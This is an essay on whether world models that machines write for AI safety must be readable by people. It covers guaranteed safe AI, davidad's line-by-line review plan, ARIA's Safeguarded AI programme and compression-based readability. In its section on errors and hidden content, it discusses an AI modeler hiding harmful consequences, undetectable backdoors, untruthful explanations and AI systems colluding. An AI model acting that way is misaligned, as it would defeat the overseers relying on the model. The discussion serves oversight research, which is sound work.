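# Must Machine-Generated World Models Be Readable by Humans?

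## What a machine-generated world model is and how long it could be

A world model is a representation of how some part of the world works, which people or machines use to predict what follows from an event or action. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald et al., 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. For example, someone might think through whether a bridge design would work before building it. AI researchers took up the idea in the 1960s, but for decades their systems handled only narrow environments with explicit rules. Machines can now learn world models from data or write them.

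Several AI safety proposals would have machines produce a model of a large part of the world. Overseers, the people or institutions responsible for judging whether an AI system, its model or its plan is acceptable, would rely on that model when they decide what an AI may do. Much of the commercial work on world models is narrower in scope and concerns systems that generate video or three-dimensional scenes in which a user or a robot can act. A model of the kind proposed for AI safety could be extremely long. Researchers disagree about whether people must be able to read it, whether they could, and what might replace reading if they can't.

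### A thermostat's model of a room

The simplest thermostat has no world model. It switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. A more elaborate one could use a rule that predicts the temperature ten minutes ahead:

next temperature = present temperature + 0.5 (if the heater is on) − 0.02 × (present temperature − outdoor temperature)

If the room is at 18 degrees and the air outside is at 5, the rule gives 18.24 degrees with the heater on and 17.74 with it off. The rule is a small world model because the thermostat can use it to compute both temperatures before switching the heater on or off.

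The rule describes the room using only the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the state of the heater. The concepts and objects a model uses to describe the world are its ontology, and this rule's ontology doesn't include windows. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the room loses heat faster than the rule allows for, so the predictions are too warm, and a reader could not find the reason by studying the rule.

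### Weights, code and prose

A machine could hold the same knowledge of the room in at least three forms. One is a small neural network, which an engineer might train on a log of past temperatures. A network with three inputs, sixteen intermediate units and one output contains 81 adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the outputs match the log. These learned numbers are called weights, and they determine what the network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Large networks work on the same principle. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta developed and lets anyone download, consists of 405 billion weights and a vastly smaller, human-written program that does arithmetic on them, as *A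 Full Description of an LLM* explains.

A world model can also take the form of program code or equations, like the rule for the room. Language models can already write such models for small domains. For *One Life to Learn* (2025), researchers rebuilt Crafter, a game-like test environment, so that a structured text describes its entire state and a single program computes the next state from the current one and the player's action. A language model can then try to reconstruct that program by writing code. In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues build a model from many small programs. They report that earlier work on program-structured models had covered only natural-language tasks and grid worlds. *Modeling open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models* describes a design in which a language model gathers the knowledge relevant to one situation and writes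 a small probabilistic program for that situation alone. The researchers tested it on short stories about sporting contests.

Prose is the form most people would call readable, but it tends to be less exact than code. *Coding World Models with LLMs*, a personal web page, compares the two for a cart with a pole balanced on it. The code computes the pole's next angular speed from its present speed, a friction factor and the speed of the cart. The page's author could not have written down that equation but can play the balancing game after a trial or two, and suggests that a player's mental model is closer to a few plain statements, such as that a push to the left moves the cart a little to the left and tips the pole a bit to the right. Those statements get the directions right but give no quantities. Whether that is good enough depends on what the overseer wants from the model.

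### What overseers would use it for

One use of a world model is to check plans. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an incident commander who faces a wildfire and needs to know which roads are passable, which hospitals people can reach and where the power grid will fail next. With a world model that combined these forecasts, the commander could test an evacuation plan before ordering it. An overseer could test a plan proposed by an AI system in the same way.

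A stricter use of a world model is proof, and the room model is simple enough to give an example. Suppose the room must never fall below 16 degrees, the outdoor temperature never drops below −5, and the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is below 17 and off otherwise. Under the model's rule, a room at 17 or above with the heater off cools to no less than 16.56 in ten minutes. A room between 16 and 17 with the heater on ends the ten minutes at no less than 16.08. So a room that starts at 16 degrees or more stays at 16 or more after every step, for as long as the thermostat runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this general kind for advanced AI systems, and defines them as holding relative to the world model. The proof about the room is sound, but the model leaves out open windows, and one in January would still take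 the room below 16 degrees.

The content of a world model matters to an overseer as well as its output. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the model is faulty, every system trained in it, every certificate that rests on it and every decision that draws on it inherits the fault with no visible sign. A model can also predict well and still omit what an overseer needs to know. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the example of a driving model that has learned that poor visibility goes together with collisions. An overseer also needs to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and at what point the car has left the validated conditions. Zou says current world models often leave out such assumptions and limits.

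Some researchers also want to learn new science from these models. Sharkey and colleagues describe "microscope AI", in which scientists train a network on data and then study the network to find the patterns it has learned. Researchers have extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters, and others have found previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell produces. The goal of this work is human understanding, whereas the commander in the wildfire could make do with a correct answer.

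### Pages and reader-years

A general-purpose world model is still a research goal, so any estimate of its length has to be based on an existing system, and large language models are the obvious choice. An estimate based on the size of their weights may be too high, because the weights hold not only a great deal of information about the world but also grammar, style and much else that an overseer would not need. It may also be too low, because a model good enough to judge an advanced AI's plans might have to contain more than today's systems do.

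One trillion weights is a realistic round number. The table of model sizes in *Large Language Models* includes Switch-C, a 2021 system with 1.57 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Printed 500 to a page, a trillion weights would fill two billion pages, and Llama 3.1 405B would fill 810 million.

Will Douglas Heaven writes in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) that a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles with paper, roughly the area of San Francisco. That is just under two billion sheets of American letter paper, with about 100 numbers on each. The page count is the same as for the trillion weights, although this model is a fifth of the size, because the numbers are spaced more widely. At Heaven's density, a trillion weights would need about ten billion sheets. Such page counts are accurate only to within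 an order of magnitude.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. A billion pages of 500 words each contain 500 billion words. If they were ordinary text, reading them at that speed would take about 2.1 billion minutes, or 35 million hours. A person who reads 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year reads for 2,000 hours, so the whole text would take about 17,500 reader-years. If 17,500 people shared the work, they could finish in a year, but each would have read only about 57,000 pages, less than one part in 17,000 of the total.

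The result does not depend much on who reads. Most adults in Brysbaert's data read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which puts the total between about 13,900 and 23,800 reader-years. Even speed reading at 1,000 words a minute would take over 4,000 reader-years, and Brysbaert, citing work by Rayner and colleagues, says nobody can read faster than that without a severe loss of understanding. The true figure would probably be higher than 17,500 reader-years, because a technical description full of unfamiliar concepts is slower to read than ordinary non-fiction, and the calculation leaves no time for rereading a passage, checking it, or telling a colleague about it.

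### Why printed weights are not a report

The two billion pages of weights and the billion pages of prose are different objects, and neither figure is an estimate of the other. A person could read all trillion weights and learn nothing about the world, because a single weight has no meaning apart from the others. The weights are also only part of the computation, since a running network uses them to compute many more numbers, which are different for every input. Sharkey and colleagues report research showing that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of thing, so even the obvious units of a network are hard to interpret.

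To get meaning out of weights, people have to break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test it. This work is called interpretability, the study of how to make the inner workings of AI models understandable to people. It can be hard even for tiny networks. One small network learned to add numbers the way a clock does, starting again from zero after a fixed maximum. It used Fourier transforms, a technique that breaks a signal into waves, where a person would just carry. The researchers understood this only in retrospect.

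The length of the readable result is an open question. A model's description length in a given language is the number of symbols needed to write it down in that language, and a model with a short description length is compact. For the room, the formula is far shorter than the 81 weights. If large networks contain many such regularities, a readable version of a trillion weights might fill a small fraction of two billion pages. It could instead be long if most of what a network has learned consists of exceptions and special cases that each take a sentence or a paragraph to explain. Sharkey and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how much of the computation in real networks could be translated cleanly into symbolic code, or how long that code would be.

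Reading time is proportional to length. A readable version of a million pages would take one person about 17.5 years to read, or a team of eighteen about a year. Ten billion pages would take one person about 175,000 years.

### Three grades of access

The word "readable" covers more than one relation between people and a text of this size, and it helps to separate three.

A model is readable in full if people could read and understand every part of it, dividing the work if necessary. No one has to hold all of it in mind. Dan Mossing, a researcher at OpenAI, says of large language models in MIT Technology Review that "You can never really fully grasp it in a human brain". The same is true of a large country's tax law, but lawyers still read it.

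A model is readable in parts if people can find any chosen part and understand it without reading the rest. This takes more than clear sentences. If a billion pages of plain English had no index and every page depended on a thousand others, people could read it all in 17,500 reader-years, but it would be useless to someone with a week to answer one question. Networks in their raw form are hard to read in parts. The AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude handles the claim that bananas are yellow, and found one mechanism for the color of bananas and a separate one for the truth of the statement "Bananas are yellow". A reader who had found only one of them might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was the only mechanism involved.

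With indirect access, people learn what is in the model only through another machine's summaries or answers. For example, an overseer might ask how a plan would affect a city's water supply and receive a paragraph in reply. The model itself can then be in any form, including raw weights.

Some people hold that overseers must be able to read the entire model before relying on it. Others expect full readability because they think good compression will yield a readable text. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* calls perfect interpretability of the world model "realistically attainable". *Research Agenda*, a plan for producing world models separate from any AI agent, aims for a text about as hard to follow as a vast codebase combined with a textbook of new physics, organized from the top down so that readers can find specific information quickly. People could in principle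 read all of such a text, but a reader with limited time would read only parts. Others think a large enough model will be unreadable to humans in any notation, leaving only indirect access and perhaps a few legible fragments. Some also argue that people can use and check a model they cannot read. If so, indirect access may be enough, with people inspecting parts of the model where possible.

These positions can be compatible, because some concern what overseers need and others what they are likely to get. Someone could believe that reading a model in full is necessary but will be impossible, and would then have to conclude that overseers should not rely on such models at all.

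## The view that people must be able to read the whole model

The best argument for reading a world model in full is that safety proofs depend on it. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. Each guarantee combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification formally states which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the thermostat example, the specification was that the room never falls below 16 degrees, and working through the two cases by hand took the place of the verifier.

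Without a world model, a verifier can only check rules about a system's inputs and outputs. It could confirm that a program for screening DNA orders rejects every sequence on a list, but not that it rejects every sequence that would make people ill, because illness is not one of the program's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA screening as one application, with a world model that describes how molecular structure relates to disease. If this model wrongly treated one family of toxins as harmless, the verifier could accept a valid proof that the screening program is safe, even though the program would approve those toxins.

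Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model yields a weaker guarantee. In their formula, if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe in the model for n steps should be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The room model works in steps of ten minutes, so a thousand steps last about a week. The guarantee for that week is 99 percent if ε is one in 100,000, but 37 percent if ε is one in 1,000. The proof is the same in both cases and can't establish which value of ε is right, so people have to estimate it by testing the model, reading it, or both.

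### How strongly the proposal asks for readability

Dalrymple and colleagues write that people must be able to trust the world model, "which means that it ideally should be interpretable and understandable". The word "ideally" makes this a preference, not a requirement. Elsewhere they ask that people be able to audit or monitor the model "or relevant aspects of it" while the system runs, which also doesn't require reading the whole model. They then grade ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

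| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can see |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by humans |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, which human experts audit in full |
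| 4 | Models that a formal proof shows to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Only level 3 includes a full audit by people. Level 4 gets its extra safety from formal verification, so in principle a model that nobody had read could rank above one that experts had read in full. In practice, level 4 is far off for most purposes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense, and they note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. For a model of a city or an epidemic, level 3 is probably the highest realistic goal.

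They also expect readability and accuracy to conflict in places. A highly accurate model of human behavior would itself amount to a general intelligence, and they doubt it could also be interpretable. They propose describing a set of things each person might do, without saying which is likely, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable but makes the safety requirement harder to meet. For example, a self-driving car that has to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians do might never be able to move.

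In *Safeguarded AI*, which he wrote alone, Dalrymple (2024) asks for more. The paper sets out the thesis of a research programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple says that world models "must be audited by teams of humans", because everyone relying on a safety certificate takes them as the truth about what might happen. He concludes that people must be able to understand the language in which the models are written. Yet the thesis aims for levels 2 to 4, and level 2 involves no full audit. So either the audit could cover less than the whole model, or some of the models the programme hoped to build would have failed its own requirement.

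### Dalrymple's plan for line-by-line review

The most demanding version of the view is older than either document. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, called for a world model that "a collection of humans" fully understand, in the way people understand existing science. He has since marked that draft as largely outdated. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan at length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, after discussions with him.

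The work begins with language models close to human-level general intelligence, which Kolly and Segerie call modelers. The modelers would review about two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information, and turn what is known into a connected collection of formal models at different scales. Kolly and Segerie compare this collection to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and the other about spaceflight. The world model can usually leave out the molecules in a room, but if a robot does a chemistry experiment there, the model has to apply the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion.

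People would then verify the model line by line, though no individual would read all of it. Kolly and Segerie think the model's complexity almost rules out Python, a common programming language, and that the project would probably need a new language. The modelers would submit their work in patches small enough for a single expert in the relevant field to understand fully. A version-control system, like those programmers use to track changes to code, would record every edit, along with stakeholders' approvals, disapprovals and discussions. davidad adds that it would record where reviewers defer to one another and where they agree to disagree.

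People would use the world model to produce plans only after this. Other language models would help people state what they want in the world model's formal language, an AI system would learn to act inside the world model, and a verifier would check its strategy before anyone tried it in the real world.

davidad wanted to tune some of the modelers to look for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. These sequences would give reviewers some help, since an expert who skims past a faulty equation might still notice at once that a sealed room heats itself in the model.

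He cites Google's codebase as a precedent for work on this scale, and says that at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines. At 50 lines to a page, five billion lines would fill 100 million pages, a tenth of the billion pages considered earlier. But Google's engineers wrote and reviewed their code over many years, in languages they already knew. Three readings of a billion pages of ordinary prose would take about 52,500 reader-years.

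The shortage of qualified readers may be a worse problem than the number of pages. The plan represents uncertainty with infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that lets a planner consider many world models at once and prepare for the worst of them. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, claims only three people fully understand the series of articles presenting it. Kolly and Segerie also mention AlgebraicJulia, a software project that tries to make similarly abstract mathematics usable by non-mathematicians, as a sign that better tools could help.

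### Errors and hidden content

Several worries lie behind the demand for readable models, and some support it better than others. One is that an unread model will contain mistakes that nobody notices. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in new situations, and that using powerful AI will itself create such situations. Tests on past data cannot cover these, but reading the model sometimes can. For example, the temperature rule would pass every test made with the windows shut, but someone who already thinks of windows can see that it has no term for one.

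Reading is a poor check on other kinds of mistake. One likely objection that davidad himself lists is that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He also warns that a fully transparent model can hide bias in its free parameters, the numbers that its equations leave open. If the heat-loss figure in the temperature rule were 0.03 when it should be 0.02, hardly anyone would notice by reading the rule, but a day of thermometer measurements would reveal the error. Reviewing a model in small patches can also miss errors in how the patches connect. In the chemistry example, one expert could correctly approve the account of the reactions and another the account of the room, while the rule for switching between them missed a case.

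Reading and testing therefore catch different mistakes, so an overseer who can do both is better off than one who can do only one. That is a good reason to want a readable model, but a weaker reason to insist on reading every page, because if mistakes are accidental, a random sample of pages gives a fair idea of how common they are.

Reading a sample of the model is much less useful if the machine that wrote it is hiding something. The modelers in Dalrymple's plan are very capable AI systems whose goals nobody has verified. A system that wanted people to adopt a harmful plan could omit the chain of events by which the plan does harm, and the verifier would find the plan safe. If the evidence is on a single page, a person who reads a random tenth of the model has a one in ten chance of seeing it. Testing could also fail. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that someone can plant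 a backdoor in an AI system, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off, and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A world model made of weights could presumably contain one.

The possibility of deliberate concealment is the strongest reason to read the whole model, but it also makes reading harder because the author may be working against the reader. Reviewers who ask a language model to explain a difficult passage have to trust the explanation, and davidad warns that such explanations are often untruthful and cannot replace an understanding of the formal text. A second AI could check the first, but the two might collude. He thinks large, carefully arranged groups of AI systems could make collusion very unlikely. If only two unconstrained systems play against each other, he expects collusion to become nearly certain as they become more capable.

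Davidad's proposal has a defense against omissions that does not depend on readers. As a commenter on his post describes it, people treat their model as a set of possible models, and a plan passes only if it is safe in all of them. A harmful plan then fails as long as one model includes the harm. This works well when people are honestly unsure which model is right, but less well if the same machine wrote every model and left the same thing out of each.

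### Accountability and human understanding

Some objections to unreadable models apply even to correct ones. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach makes democratic oversight easier. In other safety-critical industries, they write, developers have to state every assumption behind the claim that a system is safe enough, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Suppose an AI system relies on a world model when it closes a flood barrier, and the water flows into a neighboring town. The residents would want to know what the model assumed about their town and who approved that assumption. If the assumption is spread over a trillion weights, it may be impossible to answer them.

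This is a serious objection to indirect access, but meeting it does not require anyone to read the whole model. The residents need the pages about the barrier and the town, probably with an engineer to explain them. Being able to read parts of the model would be enough, provided that they can ask for any part. The notation matters more than the length, since publishing a model does little for the public if only a few people can follow the mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues also base their argument about democracy mainly on the safety specification, which outsiders can discuss without understanding the whole world model.

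They make a similar argument about rivals. Several nuclear treaties succeeded in large part because each side could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military use. Proofs of safety could give the same kind of assurance to states or companies that distrust one another. But a proof will reassure a rival only if the rival accepts the world model behind it. A government is unlikely to accept a competitor's model that its own experts cannot examine, and it might well want them to examine all of it.

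Another worry is that people would learn nothing from a model they cannot read. davidad turns this into a safety principle, which he calls factoring learned information through human understanding. Under this principle, what an AI system learns must pass through human understanding before it affects the world, instead of the system acting on it directly. Anything people cannot understand is lost at that step, so it cannot affect the world.

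He accepts that L is larger than H and proposes discarding whatever does not fit. He thinks this is probably feasible for world models but not for policies, the rules by which an AI chooses its actions. In Go, for example, the rules of the game make up a simple world model, but the best way to play is far beyond human understanding. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about chess.

The drawback is that people following this principle would have to do without the best forecasts of an epidemic if those forecasts depended on a pattern that no one could put into words. The plan also doesn't promise much new knowledge in exchange. Dalrymple expects the modeling stage mostly to consolidate science that people already understand. The inventive work would happen in the policies, which nobody would have to understand. The applications he later favored for ARIA were also ones where scientists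 already agree on the basics. The wish to learn is therefore a reason to want readable passages in a world model, but a weak reason to make full readability a condition of safety.

### Objections about cost, scale and missing prototypes

Kolly and Segerie expect the plan to be so slow and expensive that the major AI companies would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year. They also think it needs AI very close to human-level general intelligence, which leaves little time to finish before someone builds AI at that level. Dalrymple told them it would be one of the most significant science projects in history but cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

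One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post tested this estimate with a modest goal, a screen that reliably shows which program is running on a computer. An AI could interfere with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the defenders. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or whether people would have to formally verify all the hardware and software, and how much that would cost. Another commenter answered that the model need not contain the flaws. During training, people could penalize any action that the model cannot confidently show to be safe, and the AI would learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The first commenter agreed that single actions are easier to guarantee than an entire computer system, but still did not expect even this small guarantee soon for an AI that does useful work.

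A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation objected to the scale of the world model, which Kolly and Segerie had written would "only" need to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. The commenter replied that simulating the quantum behavior of atomic nuclei in a single cube one nanometer across takes days on hundreds of processor cores, and that simulations still cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. The commenter did not consider the problem fatal, and suggested that people could keep the social and scientific parts of the model separate and carry out the AI's proposed experiments themselves, under tight security. Another commenter thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than six, and a third called the plan's rigor infeasible and preferred a less precise model that might give 80 percent confidence.

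Most of these criticisms would apply to any formal model of the world, including one that nobody could read. The drawback specific to having people read the model is that reviewing it would take time and training enough reviewers would take years.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three responses to the more general complaint that the world is too complex to model. First, they say that a model can include its own uncertainty. Second, they argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be an unreadable one inside the AI, so it doesn't follow that a readable model would be accurate enough. Third, they say that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer for a model that people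 can read, but in an unreadable one the assumptions are about as hidden as they were before.

Critics have also complained that the plan lacks a working example. A commenter on Dalrymple's post told him that if the mathematics works, a much smaller example should work too, and reported that Dalrymple agreed. Kolly and Segerie's roadmap included a toy version of Super Mario, built with infra-Bayesian methods, in a first stage of research planned for the third quarter of 2023. Two years after the plan first appeared, critics were still complaining that nobody had published a working example. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom Kolly and Segerie quote, was skeptical that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out, but thought it rare for someone to have both such hopes and a plan that might be feasible if they did.

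### What became of the plan at ARIA

Dalrymple pursued a version of his ideas with public money. The programme at ARIA has been running since mid-2024 and, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, has £59 million in funding. Its original goal was to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a world model to keep an autonomous AI within agreed limits. One part of the programme would build a common language for models, specifications and proofs. Another would adapt advanced AI to write world models with human experts and to search for proofs about those models. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing electricity grids.

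ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine learning part and funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It then canceled the award. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explains he would more likely than not have chosen none of the teams. General-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive without the programme's help.

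A new version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. In it Ammann, the new programme director, wrote that the £18 million had gone into a larger, open-source toolkit for mathematical modeling and verification. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

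Human auditing is still part of the programme, but Ammann now wants it to focus on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, because people will still have to take those on trust as machines take over the search for proofs. The tools should bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and keep the remaining work legible enough for a thorough review. The toolkit would store programs and proofs as structured objects designed for AI agents, which she expects to be its heaviest users, rather than as ordinary text files. A small team of people would oversee a much larger number of agents instead of reading every line.

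The move to cybersecurity also leaves people much less to read. The world model for a piece of secure software consists mainly of the inputs it may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. Experts can plausibly read all of that, even if the proof is enormous. Success with a firewall would therefore be good evidence that machines can produce such proofs, but little evidence that people could review a model of a city or an economy. Ammann still lists such applications, including epidemiology and climate, as later goals, and suggests that scientific models may have to be shown to be consistent rather than proved correct.

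Most of what she describes is still an aim. Her precedent for formally verified software under attack is a US defense project that was complete before ARIA's programme began. In that project, verified components held up against expert hackers on a crewed helicopter. ARIA accepted proposals for verified security software until 1 July 2026. It has not yet announced the winners, and now takes further proposals on a rolling basis. Each funded team will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what it builds. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

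Machines have become much better at writing the kind of text Dalrymple wanted people to check. Ammann cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers two to 17 weeks. The toolkit has 16,000 lines of code, or 320 pages at 50 lines per page. World models written as programs are the most promising kind for line-by-line review, but they have so far covered much simpler subjects. PoE-World and the rebuilt Crafter environment both model games, where researchers can compare a learned rule with what the game does. Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models trained on human code to write readable world models more or less by default, and see predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

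## The view that a well-compressed model will be readable

Dalrymple's plan relies on years of human review to make a world model readable. Thane Ruthenis, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, thinks the right kind of compression would produce a readable model automatically. He published *Research Agenda* in September 2025, under the heading "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". The finished model would be a text with no goals of its own. People would search it for knowledge that could make AI safe, such as a complete method for interpreting neural networks. He optimistically expects the work to take three to five years.

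### From chunks to the shortest description

The argument begins with how people cope with complexity. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they can still reason about a human body or an economy by chunking. They divide the body into organs, the organs into tissues and the tissues into cells, understand each part separately, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. They also work downward, in steps that are each simple once the earlier ones are done. Someone who wonders how a trade war will affect a friend's job can think about the economy, then the friend's employer, then the job, and ignore every other company.

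Ruthenis infers from the success of chunking that the world itself divides into levels. People can predict what a heart does without tracking every atom in it, so a summary of the high-level state must capture most of what the low-level parts have in common. That would be a fact about the world, so a machine could discover the same levels.

The next step concerns compression. A description is lossless if a program can reconstruct the original data from it exactly. If two pieces of data share information, describing them separately records the shared part twice. In the notation of information theory,

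H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H is the average number of bits it takes to describe something and I is the information that X and Y share. The shortest lossless description should therefore record each shared pattern only once. Ruthenis expects that a good enough compressor, given a large and varied body of data, would have to find the world's levels in order to save that space.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* sketches a procedure that goes through every possible group of variables in the data and creates a new variable for whatever the whole group shares. It then removes from each new variable anything that a larger group also shares, and deletes the new variables that end up empty. The rest form a hierarchy. For a toy store's stock list, the top variable might hold what all the products have in common, and a lower one what the toys have in common. Two more might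 hold what is particular to toy cars and to construction sets. A LEGO car would combine all four with a few details of its own.

Someone who wants to understand the LEGO car needs to read only the entries above it, not the rest of the store, so the model would be readable in parts. But the entry for toys contains only what turns an unspecified product into a toy, and Ruthenis accepts that such an entry may mean nothing by itself.

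The last step is choosing a language, since a compressor that could use any code might produce something as opaque as weights. *Research Agenda* proposes measuring length in a language people already know, such as Python. The compressor could still introduce new terms or a new language, but their definitions would count toward the total length. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definitions would build on one another in simple steps. Defining a term with a neural network would take a lot of text, because the definition would have to list every weight. A reader could pick any passage, trace its terms back to ordinary Python, then work forward again.

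### A million products in one line

A multiplication table for the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries. Printed 500 to a page, they fill 2,000 pages and contain more than five million digits. One line of Python generates them all:

`[a*b for a in range(1, 1001) for b in range(1, 1001)]`

Understanding this line is more useful than having read the 2,000 pages, because the rule also gives 1,001 times 1,001. If Python had no multiplication, a short definition could build it from repeated addition, and another could build powers from repeated multiplication. Ruthenis has simple steps like these in mind. A neural network would do badly here, because even one with 81 weights would take several hundred characters to write down and would almost certainly get many of the products wrong.

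Now suppose a printer has changed 100 entries at random. The shortest lossless description of the printed table is the rule followed by 100 exceptions, each giving a position and the wrong number printed there. The exceptions would take over 1,000 characters, about twenty times as many as the rule, and a reader would learn nothing about multiplication from them.

Real data is full of such accidents. Language models don't store most of them, because their compression is lossy. According to Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, tens of terabytes of training data become a model measured in gigabytes, which can reconstruct the data only approximately. A lossless description would have to preserve every typing error, and most of it would probably be corrections that no overseer needs. A commenter on Ruthenis's series suggested a measure of complexity that leaves out uniform noise, and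 Ruthenis thought it an acceptable substitute. Overseers would then have only the rules to read, but nobody knows how long the rules for the whole world would be.

### The invariance theorem

People designed Python for their own convenience, and some other language might suit the world much better. The invariance theorem limits how much that can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

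|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Here K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program in A that outputs x, and K_B(x) is the same for B. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x.

To prove this, suppose someone writes an interpreter in A that can run any program in B. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is then a program in A that outputs x. So K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. If a machine could describe the world in ten billion symbols of its own language, and an interpreter for that language took a million symbols of Python, the shortest description in Python would be at most 0.01 percent longer.

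The theorem supports the claim that requiring Python adds little length, but not that the result would be readable. The program constructed in the proof contains the machine's original text, unchanged and just as hard to follow. Llama 3.1 405B, a short program with a vast list of weights, already has this form. Ruthenis's argument also requires a chain of simple definitions to be shorter than any such program. He says this holds only if the world really divides into levels. If it doesn't, the argument fails even if the model is written in Python.

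The theorem also doesn't limit how long it takes to find a short program. *Research Agenda* infers a fixed overhead in computation from a fixed overhead in length, which doesn't follow. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every object, however long it runs. When a commenter raised this problem, Ruthenis replied that he needs a method only for data with the layered structure of our world, and that general impossibility results often don't apply to such special cases.

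This is a fair reply, but his procedure isn't yet such a method. It examines every group of variables, and 300 variables form about 10⁹⁰ groups. He admits that it is computationally intractable and that a practical version would need shortcuts. A shortcut might well find a description that is short but not the shortest, and the argument that the shortest description would be readable wouldn't automatically cover it.

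### Short programs that are hard to understand

Even the shortest program might be difficult to read. Here is another line of Python:

`g = lambda a, b: g(b, a % b) if b else a`

This line of Python finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, using a method Euclid described about 2,300 years ago. A Python programmer knows every symbol in it, but one who doesn't recognize the method has to work out what the line is for and why it always works. A descriptive name or a comment would help, but a shortest program would leave them out because they add symbols without changing the result.

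In code golf, programmers compete to write the shortest program, and the winning entries are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some "code-golfing" in his world model and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. They probably could, but each would make the model longer to make it clearer, so the clarity would come from the adjustment rather than from compression.

A reader can also understand a rule completely without knowing its consequences. Suppose we start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and then repeat. A child can follow this rule, but after decades of work mathematicians still don't know whether every starting number eventually leads to 1. An overseer who wants to know whether a plan is safe needs to know its consequences, and a very short world model might not make them any easier to work out.

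Ruthenis found a conflict between structure and brevity in his own procedure. Two independent random bits take two bits to describe. The procedure in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* adds a third variable for whether they are equal, which can't be determined from either bit alone. The description then takes three bits, so it isn't the shortest. This matters because many important concepts also depend on combinations. For example, nobody can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog.

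He calls this a "fatal problem/small inconvenience" and has not solved it. He tentatively suggests counting the laws behind the data as part of what the model has to describe, in which case the third bit might not be redundant. He warns that this idea is recent and may have an obvious flaw.

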